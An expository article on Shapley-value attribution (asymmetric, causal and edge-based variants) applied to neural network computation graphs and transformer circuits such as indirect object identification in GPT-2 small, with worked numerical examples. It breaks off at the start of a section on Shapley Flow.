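# Graph-aware Shapley values and credit along computation paths

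## The Shapley value, computation graphs and circuits

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Each player's share is the average amount they add to the result when they join, taken over every order in which the players could join. Machine learning researchers often use the rule to divide a model's prediction among its input features, but the same calculation works for a neural network's internal components or the connections between them.

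The Shapley value treats the players as an unordered set, but the parts of a neural network compute in sequence, each from the outputs of earlier parts, so one part may only pass along another's contribution. Several variants (asymmetric and causal Shapley values, Shapley Flow, recursive Shapley values and Owen values) change the rule to respect causal order, edges or groups. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse engineer trained networks, instead intervene on the network directly to trace its behaviour to small subgraphs called circuits. It is not obvious that the two approaches will credit the same edges and paths.

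### The formula and its axioms

A cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a value function $v$, which gives a number $v(S)$ for every coalition $S$ of players. Explaining a model's output requires a foreground run, which is the run to explain, and a background run, which serves as the reference. A coalition is the set of players in their foreground state, while the others stay in their background state. Its value $v(S)$ is the output in that mixed condition minus the background output. So $v(\emptyset)=0$, and $v(N)$ is the total change in output that the credits must add up to.

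The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

where the sum runs over all $n!$ joining orders $\pi$, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in that order. The bracket is $i$'s marginal contribution. Many orders put the same coalition $S$ ahead of $i$, and collecting them gives an equivalent form:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

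The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$.

*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) works through a game with three players. Alone they earn 7, 11 and 14. Players 1 and 2 together earn 18, players 1 and 3 earn 21, players 2 and 3 earn 23, and all three earn 25. The amount each player adds depends on the order in which they join. In the order 1, 2, 3, they add 7, 11 and 7. In the reverse order, player 3 adds 14, player 2 adds 9 and player 1 adds 2. Averaging over the six possible orders gives Shapley values of 32/6, 50/6 and 68/6, which sum to 25.

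Four axioms pin the rule down:

- Efficiency: the credits of all players add up to $v(N)$.
- Symmetry: if two players add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, they get the same credit.
- Dummy (or null player): a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Linearity: if one adds two games together, each player's credit in the combined game is the sum of their credits in the two.

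Shapley proved that his value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. A variant that assigns different credits must therefore either violate an axiom or change the game, by choosing different players or a different value function.

Calculating Shapley values exactly is rarely feasible because it requires the value of all $2^n$ coalitions of $n$ players. GPT-2 small, a language model that interpretability researchers have studied since its release in 2019, has 144 attention heads and therefore about $2\times10^{43}$ coalitions of heads. Rozemberczki and colleagues describe the usual alternative, which is to sample joining orders at random and average each player's marginal contributions over the sample.

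### A transformer as a computation graph

A computation graph is a directed graph without cycles, whose nodes compute values and whose edges pass them on. One can draw a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, as such a graph. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a vector, and processes the vectors with attention heads and MLP blocks. An attention head moves information from one token position to another. Its queries and keys determine which positions it draws on, and its values determine what it copies from them. An MLP block is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately.

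These components do not hand their results to the next layer in line. Each adds its output to the residual stream, a running sum of vectors, and every later component reads from that sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own. It is just the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have written. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put this in one equation:

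$$y_i=f_i\Big(y_0+\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}y_j\Big)$$

Here $y_0$ is the embedding, and $y_i$ is the output of layer $i$, which applies the function $f_i$ to the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each term inside the bracket corresponds to an edge $j\to i$. The same construction works for single attention heads and MLP blocks.

A component in the last layer therefore has an incoming edge from every component in every earlier layer, so the graph is dense. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. They stress that the analyst chooses the level of detail, so the nodes may be whole heads, single neurons, or heads at particular token positions. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compare recent reasoning models before and after post-training using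 a plain version of the graph, whose nodes are the input, the heads, the MLP blocks and the output.

A path is a chain of edges from the input to the output. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, illustrate this with a network of two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream:

$$G(x)=f_1\big(f_0(x)+x\big)+f_0(x)+x$$

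The input $x$ occurs four times on the right, once for each path. It can reach the output directly, through $f_0$ alone, through $f_1$ alone, or through $f_0$ and then $f_1$. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. The last two of these four paths both enter $f_1$. If $f_1$ is nonlinear, the effect of each depends on whether the other is active, so neither contributes a fixed amount to the output, and a rule is needed to divide the credit between them. This difficulty does not arise in a one-layer transformer without MLP blocks, for which Elhage and colleagues multiply out the layers and obtain an exact sum with one term for each path.

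### Circuits and patching

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) define a circuit as a subgraph of the model that is responsible for some behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, they "knock out" everything outside it by replacing each outside component's output with its average over a set of reference sentences. They consider the circuit more faithful the closer the model's output then is to that of the full model.

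Patching is the more general operation. An experimenter replaces an internal value in one run with a value from another run and observes the change in the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in" as an example. The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one component's output with the stored one. If "Paris" becomes more likely and "Rome" less, that component carries information about the landmark. Patching traces only the difference between two runs. These two prompts share their language and form, so the experiment can't identify the components that handle English or grammar.

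The direction of patching also matters. In denoising, the experimenter inserts a value from the clean run, where the model shows the behaviour, into a corrupted run, where it does not, and looks for patches that restore the behaviour. In noising, the experimenter inserts a corrupted value into the clean run and looks for patches that break the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that denoising tests whether a component is sufficient and noising tests whether it is necessary, and that neither result implies the other. In game terms, denoising one component roughly tests it as the first player to join, and noising roughly tests it as the last.

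Patches also differ in how much of the graph they change. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) distinguishes three levels. Node patching replaces a component's output for everything downstream. Edge patching replaces the value along one connection, so only one destination receives the new value. Path patching, which the paper calls branch ablation, changes the signal along one complete route from input to output. Each level tests a narrower causal claim than the one before it and usually takes more compute.

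Wang and colleagues introduced a form of path patching that lies between the last two. The sender is one attention head, and there are one or more receivers, such as the queries of later heads. They first record all activations on an original sentence and on an altered one. In a third run, on the original sentence, they give the sender its altered output, freeze all other heads at their original values, and record the values that reach the receivers. In a fourth run, they insert those values at the receivers and let the rest of the model recompute. The resulting change measures the sender's effect on the receivers, excluding paths through a third head. MLP blocks in between do recompute, so the "direct" connection may still pass through them.

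Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalise the method to any set of paths in any computation graph. They copy shared parts of the graph until each path has its own copy of the input, then feed the altered input to the chosen copies and the original to the rest. In the two-layer example above, the four occurrences of $x$ become four separate variables. The result corresponds to what Judea Pearl calls a path-specific effect in work on causal mediation.

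Heimersheim and Nanda describe two structures that path patching can distinguish but node patching, which patches whole components, cannot. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Path patching can distinguish them because only the second has a direct connection from A to the output.

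### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The best-studied circuit in a language model comes from the same paper by Wang and colleagues. It performs indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The researchers measure success by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 and scores the right name higher 99.3% of the time. For the altered sentences, they keep the template but use three unrelated names, so that no name repeats.

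They worked backwards from the output with path patching and found 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first, and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
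| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same duplication signal by another route, from the output of the Previous Token heads |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
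| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over the copying when an experimenter knocks out the Name Movers |

In the circuit's main path, Duplicate Token and Induction heads detect the repetition, and S-Inhibition heads pass this information to the Name Movers, which write the answer. Normally only the Name Movers act on the output directly, but they depend on the earlier heads to select which name to copy.

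The evidence for the circuit is good but has some gaps. With everything else knocked out, these heads keep 87% of the full model's logit difference. But when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated for most of the loss. They therefore added a stricter test, completeness, which checks whether the circuit and the model still agree after the same heads are removed from both. Random removals caused little disagreement, but a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the full model's original logit difference. The results also depend on the method of testing. Miller and colleagues note that the circuit is a claim about edges, while its published faithfulness score comes from knocking out nodes.

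Circuits, like Shapley values, depend on which runs are chosen. Even the claim that GPT-2 small "can do" IOI depends on the measure and the wording of the prompts. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) counted a success only when the model produced the right name, and found 79.7% accuracy on 300 prompts. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys".

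### A small example: A, B and Y

A much simpler example, constructed for this text, has a relay like the one in the IOI circuit. Component A goes from 0 in the background run to 1 in the foreground run. Component B computes $B=2A$, so it goes from 0 to 2. The output is $Y=A+B$, which goes from 0 to 3. The graph has three edges, A→B, A→Y and B→Y, and two paths from A to the output, A→Y and A→B→Y.

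Let A and B be the players, each patched separately. A component in the coalition takes its foreground value, and a component outside it stays at its background value whatever happens upstream. With A alone in the coalition, $Y=1+0=1$. With B alone, $Y=0+2=2$. With both, $Y=3$. A adds 1 and B adds 2 whichever joins first, so the ordinary Shapley value credits A with 1 and B with 2. The credits sum to 3, as efficiency requires.

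The arithmetic is correct, but A is B's only source. If A had stayed at 0, B would have too, so all of B's 2 came from A. In the coalition with B alone, B is 2 while A is 0, a state that the network never reaches on its own.

If the edge A→B is removed and B rises from 0 to 2 for an independent reason, the four coalition values stay the same, and so do the Shapley values. The two graphs give the same game, so no rule that uses only $v$ can tell them apart. These coalition values depend on patching A and B separately. Patching A and letting B recompute, as in ordinary node patching, raises Y by the full 3. Patching only the edge A→Y raises it by 1, and changing only the signal along A→B→Y raises it by 2. All of these measurements are correct, but they answer different questions about the same three equations.

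So the 2 that reaches Y through B could plausibly be credited to the origin of the change, to the last link before the output, to the connection that carried it, or to A and B as a group.

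## Asymmetric and causal Shapley values

Giving A some of the credit for what B does requires either dropping one of Shapley's axioms or changing the game. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) drops the symmetry axiom and lets some joining orders count more than others. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) keeps the axioms and changes the value function, so that a player who joins also affects the players downstream of it. In both methods the players are still nodes. They represent a model's input features, such as a person's age and education, and the causal relations between them are in the world rather than inside the model.

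### Three value functions

A value function has to specify what happens to the players outside the coalition. The A, B and Y example held them at their values in one background run. Papers on feature attribution more often average over a data set, and they disagree about which average to take. Let $x$ be the input to explain, $f$ the model, $S$ the coalition and $\bar S$ the remaining features. The marginal, conditional and interventional value functions are

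$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\right]$$

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\right]$$

$$v_{\text{do}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid do(X_S=x_S)\right]$$

For the empty coalition all three equal the model's average output, so the credits divide the difference between this prediction and the average one.

The marginal function draws the missing features from the whole data set, whatever the coalition contains. This can produce impossible combinations, such as "never married" with "husband" in census data, as Frye and colleagues point out. The conditional function avoids this by drawing the missing features only from cases that match the coalition. But it can credit a feature the model never uses, if that feature carries information about one the model does use.

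The interventional function uses Judea Pearl's do-operator, $do(X=x)$, which sets $X$ to $x$ from outside. This cuts $X$ off from its usual causes but leaves its effects free to respond. For example, season affects temperature, so observing a warm day makes summer more likely, but heating the air would not change the season. A given temperature therefore changes the probability of each season only under the conditional function, while a given season changes the probable temperatures under both.

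The right value function depends on the system one wants to explain. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal one. They distinguish features in the world from the model's inputs. If an analyst types in a new temperature, the season in the next field doesn't change. Intervening on one input therefore leaves the others unchanged, and $v_{\text{do}}$ reduces to $v_{\text{marg}}$. This is why "interventional Shapley values" often means the marginal kind. Heskes and colleagues do not separate features from inputs, and they call their own version "causal" to avoid confusion. Do-Shapley values are closely related. According to *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026), both methods intervene on nodes, but causal Shapley values explain the model's prediction and do-Shapley values explain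 the real outcome.

### Asymmetric values: weighting the joining orders

Frye and colleagues replace the equal weight $1/n!$ with any probability distribution $w$ over joining orders:

$$\phi_i^{(w)}=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Efficiency still holds, because the marginal contributions within any single order add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, and so does a weighted average over orders. Linearity and the dummy axiom also hold order by order. Symmetry fails unless the weights treat interchangeable players alike. Frye and colleagues state, citing older theorems, that only rules of this form satisfy the three remaining axioms. Game theorists have long called these rules quasivalues or random-order values. The axioms do not determine $w$, so it has to be chosen on other grounds.

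Frye and colleagues take the feature ordering from causal knowledge. If two features carry exactly the same information about the prediction, symmetry forces an equal split of the credit. But when one feature is the deterministic cause of the other, they argue, an analyst might prefer to give all the credit to the cause and none to the effect.

Frye and colleagues describe two ways to weight the feature orders. The causes-first choice, which they call distal, gives equal weight to every order in which known causes come before their effects, and no weight to the rest. A cause then gets credit for everything its value reveals about the features after it, and an effect gets only what it adds once its causes are known. The effects-first choice, or proximate, reverses the order, so a cause gets only what it adds once its effects are known. The causes-first choice shifts credit from effects to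 causes only if the value function includes the information a cause gives about its effects. Frye and colleagues use the conditional value function throughout.

The method does not need a full causal graph. An analyst who knows only that age comes before the other features can put age first and average over all orders of the rest. With no causal knowledge, the method gives ordinary Shapley values, and with a complete causal ordering it may use just one order. The coalition form of the formula becomes more complicated, because a coalition's weight no longer depends only on its size, as it does in ordinary Shapley values. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) notes that the weight depends on which coalition and which player are involved.

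In their main experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a small neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. It used 12 features and reached 84.7% accuracy on held-out data in which 76% of people belonged to the larger class. They kept only the feature orders that place age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which included education and marital status. These make up $4!\times 8!$ of the $12!$ possible orders, or one in 495. They averaged the credits over many people to measure how much each feature contributes to the model's accuracy, which they define unusually as how often a label drawn at random from the predicted probabilities would be right.

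Frye and colleagues compared ordinary marginal values, ordinary conditional values and causes-first conditional values. The marginal version gave marital status more credit than relationship, which records a person's role in the household. The conditional version gave the two equal credit because they are closely correlated. Sex received fairly little credit under ordinary Shapley values but the most of any feature under the causes-first rule, at roughly 3% of the accuracy. They explain that sex predicts marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, so it predicts income fairly well on its own.

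This result illustrates the rule more than it tests it. The paper points out that the four features placed first could only keep or gain credit compared with the ordinary conditional values. It also had no independent record of how much credit sex should receive.

A second experiment, on made-up college admissions data, also uses the effects-first order. In one data set, gender affects admission only through the department a person applies to. In the other, it also works through unreported referrals, which men receive more often. Frye and colleagues put department before gender, so gender gets credit only for what it adds once the department is known. That credit vanished in the first data set but not in the second.

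### Causal values: changing the value function

Heskes and colleagues return to weighting all orderings equally and put $v_{\text{do}}$ into the ordinary Shapley formula, so all four axioms hold for the new game. Causal knowledge enters because, when a feature joins the coalition, every downstream feature that has not yet joined responds.

This lets them split each contribution in two. Let $P$ be the players who joined before $i$, and $R$ those who have yet to join after $i$. Then

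$$\text{direct}=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_{P\cup i},X_R)\mid do(x_P)\right]-v_{\text{do}}(P)$$

$$\text{indirect}=v_{\text{do}}(P\cup i)-\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_{P\cup i},X_R)\mid do(x_P)\right]$$

In the term that the two lines share, the model receives the new value of $i$, but the features in $R$ keep the distribution they had before $i$ was set. The change from $v_{\text{do}}(P)$ to this term is the direct effect, and the further change when the features in $R$ respond to $i$ is the indirect effect. The two effects add up to $i$'s marginal contribution, so averaging each over all orders splits $i$'s Shapley value into a direct and an indirect part. Marginal Shapley values have no indirect part, because features outside the coalition don't respond to those in it.

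A model that ignores one of its two features shows how the methods differ. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=\beta x_2$, where both features have mean zero and $\mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid x_1]=\alpha x_1$. The correlation could arise in four ways that are indistinguishable from the data alone. The table shows how much of $\alpha\beta x_1$ each method assigns to $X_1$ in each case. The rest of $\beta x_2$ goes to $X_2$.

| Source of the correlation | Marginal | Conditional | Conditional, causes-first | Causal | Causal, causes-first |
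|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ causes $X_2$ | none | half | all | half | all |
| $X_2$ causes $X_1$ | none | half | none | none | none |
| A hidden common cause | none | half | half | none | none |
| Each affects the other | none | half | half | half | half |

In the row for a hidden common cause, changing $X_1$ would not affect $X_2$ or the prediction, yet both conditional methods give $X_1$ half the credit. Restricting the order in which features join the coalition cannot fix this, because neither feature comes before the other in the causal order.

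Where $X_1$ does cause $X_2$, Heskes and colleagues suggest that people often blame the root cause when events follow one another in time, which favours giving $X_1$ all the credit. In other cases, people seem to imagine several scenarios and average over them, which favours splitting the credit equally. Heskes and colleagues leave it to user studies to establish which explanations people find useful.

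In practice few analysts know the full causal graph, so Heskes and colleagues use chain graphs. The analyst sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order. For each group $\tau$, the analyst also has to say why its members are correlated beyond what earlier groups explain. Either they share a hidden cause (the set $\mathcal{C}$) or they influence one another (the set $\mathcal{M}$). Writing $pa(\tau)$ for the features in the parent groups of $\tau$, the distribution after an intervention is

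$$P(X_{\bar S}\mid do(x_S))=\prod_{\tau\in\mathcal{C}}P(X_{\tau\cap\bar S}\mid X_{pa(\tau)\cap\bar S},x_{pa(\tau)\cap S})\prod_{\tau\in\mathcal{M}}P(X_{\tau\cap\bar S}\mid X_{pa(\tau)\cap\bar S},x_{pa(\tau)\cap S},x_{\tau\cap S})$$

A program can sample from this distribution one group at a time, in causal order. It conditions each group on its parents and, if the group's members influence one another, on the values already set within the group. If the members instead share a hidden cause, setting one has no effect on the others. Putting all features into a single group gives the marginal values if they share a hidden cause and the conditional values if they influence one another. The graph is still an assumption. *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates it from the data with the PC algorithm, an automatic search method.

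Heskes and colleagues tried the method on bike rentals in Washington, D.C. in 2011 and 2012. Their model, a set of decision trees, predicted daily rentals from seven features: a time trend, two season variables, and four weather variables. They put the trend first, then season, then weather, and assumed a hidden common cause for the two season variables only. Their clearest comparison is between October 10, 2012, when the temperature was 13 degrees Celsius and the model predicted 6,117 rentals, and December 3, 2012, when the temperature was 13.27 degrees and the model predicted 6,241. Both the temperature and the predicted rentals are rather low for October and high for December.

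The marginal values gave similar explanations for the two days, with most of the credit going to temperature. The causes-first values gave heavy credit to season. The symmetric causal values credited both temperature and season, and explained each day differently. Heskes and colleagues consider this the most sensible result, but two days, one model and one data set are limited evidence, and there is no known right answer to compare the credits with.

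### The shapr package

For some years, there was little software for comparing these methods. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) describe *shapr*, an R package that computes marginal, conditional and causal Shapley values, and a Python version that calls the R code. The user specifies the causal order and which groups have a hidden common cause, and chooses whether to use all joining orders or only those that put causes first.

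The causes-first option reduces the number of coalitions. With the bike data's groups of one, two and four features, only 20 of the 128 coalitions follow the causal order: the empty coalition, the trend alone, three that add one or both season variables, and 15 that add at least one weather variable to the trend and both season variables. Causal values do not reduce this number, and they require the package to sample the missing features group by group, which can be slow with the more flexible estimation methods. Larger problems still take a lot of computation even with the causes-first restriction, and *Beyond Shapley* (2026) looks for more efficient ways to compute asymmetric values.

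Jullum and colleagues also ran four versions on the bike data. The two causes-first versions, one conditional and one causal, often gave season large credits and temperature almost none, while the ordinary conditional and marginal versions did roughly the opposite. The two causes-first versions barely differed from each other. This is expected because Heskes and colleagues prove that they coincide if no group has a hidden common cause, and here only the season variables have one. Jullum and colleagues did not include the symmetric causal values, so their results do not show whether those strike a better balance.

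### The methods applied to A, B and Y

The three-node example from the previous section, with $B=2A$ and $Y=A+B$, is small enough to show all of this by hand. Suppose A is normally 0 and only very rarely 1. The average output is then practically 0, but expectations conditional on A being 1 are still defined. Each result is a pair giving the credit for A, then the credit for B.

The empty coalition has value 0 and the full coalition has value 3 under every value function, so we only need to work out the values of the single-member coalitions.

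For the conditional function:

- Observing $A=1$ implies $B=2$, so $v(\{A\})=3$.
- Observing $B=2$ implies $A=1$, so $v(\{B\})=3$ as well.
- If A joins first, it adds 3 and B adds $3-3=0$. If B joins first, it adds 3 and A adds 0.
- The ordinary average is $\left(\tfrac{3+0}{2},\tfrac{0+3}{2}\right)=(1.5,1.5)$.

The asymmetric values use just one of these two orders. Causes-first uses A, B and gives (3, 0), while effects-first uses B, A and gives (0, 3).

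For the interventional function:

- Setting A to 1 makes B equal to 2, so $v(\{A\})=1+2=3$.
- Setting B to 2 leaves A at 0, so $v(\{B\})=0+2=2$.
- If A joins first, it adds 3 and B adds 0. If B joins first, it adds 2 and A adds $3-2=1$.
- The average is $\left(\tfrac{3+1}{2},\tfrac{0+2}{2}\right)=(2,1)$.

A's credit of 2 is 1 for its direct effect and 1 for its indirect effect. The direct effect is 1 in both orders. The indirect effect is 2 if A joins first, because B's value then follows A's, and 0 if B has already joined, so it averages 1. B gets 1, all of it direct.

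| Value function | $v(\{A\})$ | $v(\{B\})$ | All orders | Causes-first | Effects-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 2 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Conditional | 3 | 3 | (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Interventional | 3 | 2 | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | (1, 2) |

Every pair adds up to 3. The effect of the do-operator is clearest in the effects-first column. Observing $B=2$ implies that A is 1, so adding A afterwards contributes nothing. But setting B to 2 gives no information about A, so adding A still contributes its direct effect of 1.

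### Objections

The result (3, 0) gives B no credit, which is odd because B contributes 2 directly to the model's output. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2021) criticize causes-first values for this in *Shapley Flow*. In their example, a model predicts whether the pavement is slippery from the season, rain, a sprinkler and wet pavement. If the season determines everything else, it gets all the credit, even though turning off the sprinkler would change the prediction. Marginal values err in the other direction, giving the season no credit because the model does not use it directly.

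They also object that causal values force parents and children to share credit. In the three-node example, A's total effect on the output is 3 and B's is 2, but their causal values are 2 and 1. A feature can therefore lose credit just because the features it affects are also players. Heskes and colleagues split each value into direct and indirect effects, which shows that half of A's credit comes through another feature. The split does not undo the sharing, because A's indirect effect appears as 1 when the signal through B is worth 2. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg solve the problem by crediting edges instead of nodes.

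Another objection is that Frye and colleagues' framework doesn't settle whether causes or effects should go first. The census experiment puts sex before its effects, while the admissions experiment puts gender after one of its effects, the choice of department. A reviewer raised this in NeurIPS's published reviews of *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2020), and was not satisfied by the authors' promise to mention the reversal earlier in the paper. The meta-review recommends the paper but also lists the question as unanswered. The published version does explain what each order measures. Putting effects first suits the admissions case because the question there is whether gender matters beyond the choice of department. This defence is reasonable, but it means the analyst has to choose the question before using the method to assign credit.

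The results may also follow too directly from the chosen order. In another experiment, Frye and colleagues ordered 178 time steps of a brain recording from first to last. Credit fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps. One reviewer objected that the method shifts credit to earlier steps by construction, and that nobody had shown why this is the better explanation.

Reviewers also asked whether causes-first values describe the model or the data, since the method favours a cause over its effect even when the model treats them alike. Frye and colleagues answered that they mean to include the causal structure in the data, which is a different aim from explaining the prediction process alone. One reviewer accepted this account of what the method explains but still did not see why the explanation was better.

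Heskes and colleagues add the technical objection that causes-first values can change when a causal link of zero strength is declared. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. If the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed, and the output is 1, each input gets 1/4. If we then declare that $X_1$ comes before $X_2$ but has no causal effect on it, the data do not change, but the causes-first credits jump to 0 for $X_1$ and 1/2 for $X_2$. Knowing one input alone does not help to predict the output, so the input that joins last gets all the credit. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) describes how ordinary Shapley values share an interaction equally, while asymmetric ones give it to the variable that comes last in each order. Symmetric causal values do not jump, because they approach the marginal values as the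 strength of the link shrinks to zero.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) finds that, in a modified form of asymmetric Shapley values, an intermediate variable affects a feature's credit differently when the features cause the outcome than when the outcome causes the features.

Causal values had a mixed reception. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), one reviewer questioned why someone who wants to know how a model behaves without certain features should intervene on the features that remain. Heskes and colleagues clarified the definition in their reply, but the reviewer still found the choice unjustified. The paper argues that people explain events by comparing them with what is normal. Thirteen degrees is cool for early autumn and mild for winter, so the same temperature should be explained differently in the two seasons. This argument appeals to how people understand the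 world, so it will not persuade someone who only wants to understand the model.

Another reviewer thought that when two days have the same temperature, season should account for the difference in their predicted rentals, as it does under the causes-first values. A third liked the split into direct and indirect effects but saw no obvious way to extend it to many paths. That limitation matters more in a transformer than in a model with seven inputs.

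### Inside a neural network

Frye et al. and Heskes et al. apply their methods to input features. One might want to apply them to attention heads as well, because a network's causal graph is known exactly. What follows is an inference from their definitions, not a result from either paper.

Let the players be the input tokens and all the internal components. A forward pass is deterministic, so each component is a fixed function of its parents. Suppose that players outside the coalition recompute whenever something upstream changes, as under the interventional function, and that causes join before effects. When an attention head joins, all of its ancestors have already joined and have their foreground values, so the head has already computed its own foreground value from them. Adding it to the coalition sets it to the value it already has, and the output does not change.

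The head's marginal contribution is therefore zero in every order that the causes-first rule allows, so its credit is zero, as is that of every other internal component. By efficiency, all the credit goes to the inputs. The conditional function gives the same result, because observing the head adds no information once all its ancestors are known.

For the IOI task, this rule would divide the whole change in output among the name tokens that differ between the two prompts. Every head would get exactly 0, including the 26 in the published circuit. This result is true in a sense, because the prompt determines everything that follows, but it is useless for finding a circuit.

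The three-node example avoided this outcome only because A was itself a source. If we add an input X that goes from 0 to 1 and set $A=X$, the causes-first credits for X, A and B become (3, 0, 0). All the credit now goes to X instead of A, although A still does what it did before.

Frye and colleagues argue against symmetry using the case where a deterministic cause takes all the credit from its effect. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg observe that a source node gets all the credit if it determines every other node. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020) defines a node's intrinsic contribution as the information it adds beyond what it gets from its ancestors. That information comes from the node's own noise term. A head in a deterministic forward pass has no such noise, so its intrinsic contribution would also be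 zero.

Excluding the inputs from the player set does not help much, because the earliest heads then receive credit for whatever they pass on. Later heads receive credit only for the part of their signal that comes from ancestors outside the player set.

Symmetric causal values do give the heads some credit, because in many orders a head joins before its ancestors. With X added, the six joining orders give the following contributions:

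| Order | X | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, A, B | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| X, B, A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A, X, B | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A, B, X | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B, X, A | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, X | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 7/6 | 7/6 | 2/3 |

Before X became a player, A's credit was 2 and B's was 1. Adding X, which only supplies A's value, cut both credits by at least a third. In a chain of $k$ nodes that each copy the same signal, every node would get $1/k$ of the credit, so a component's score would depend on how many of these nodes the analyst chose to count.

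Effects-first orders with the interventional function have the opposite bias to causes-first ones. Each component joins after everything downstream of it, so it gets credit only for what it sends straight to the output. In this example, the resulting values are (0, 1, 2). In the IOI circuit, these orders would favour the Name Movers over the S-Inhibition heads that direct them.

The other solution is to avoid recomputation by using a patching value function, which patches each component separately, as in the original A, B and Y game. This applies the marginal approach, with a single background run, to components instead of inputs. A Name Mover keeps its background output until it joins, so adding it can change the value even after every earlier head has joined. In the small example, X now gets 0, A gets 1 and B gets 2, whatever the order.

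But A's credit now covers only its direct effect, not the full effect of changing A and letting the network run. X gets no credit because it has no edge to the output, although the whole change began at X.

The causes-first order also no longer serves its original purpose of passing credit back to the origin of a signal. It only determines which component gets the credit for interactions. Suppose the output is $A\times B$ instead of $A+B$, with A going from 0 to 1 and B from 0 to 2 as before. Patching either one alone leaves the output at 0, and patching both raises it to 2. Ordinary Shapley values give each component a credit of 1. The causes-first order gives A nothing and B the full 2, because B joins last. With recomputation, the same order would have given the full 2 to A.

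## Shapley Flow and credit for edges

The node-based rules could not give full credit both to the origin of a signal and to the components that pass it on. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg attribute this to treating nodes as the players, because a single score per node cannot show both direct and indirect effects in full. Their method, Shapley Flow, gives credit to edges instead. A signal can then receive full credit on every edge it crosses, because the credits must add up to the total across any cut separating the inputs from the output, but not along a path. An analyst can still score a node by adding up the credits of its outgoing edges.

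Like the methods of Frye and colleagues and Heskes and colleagues, Shapley Flow was designed for a model's input features. Its graph contains the features, the causal links between them, and the model's output as the last node.

### Edges as message channels

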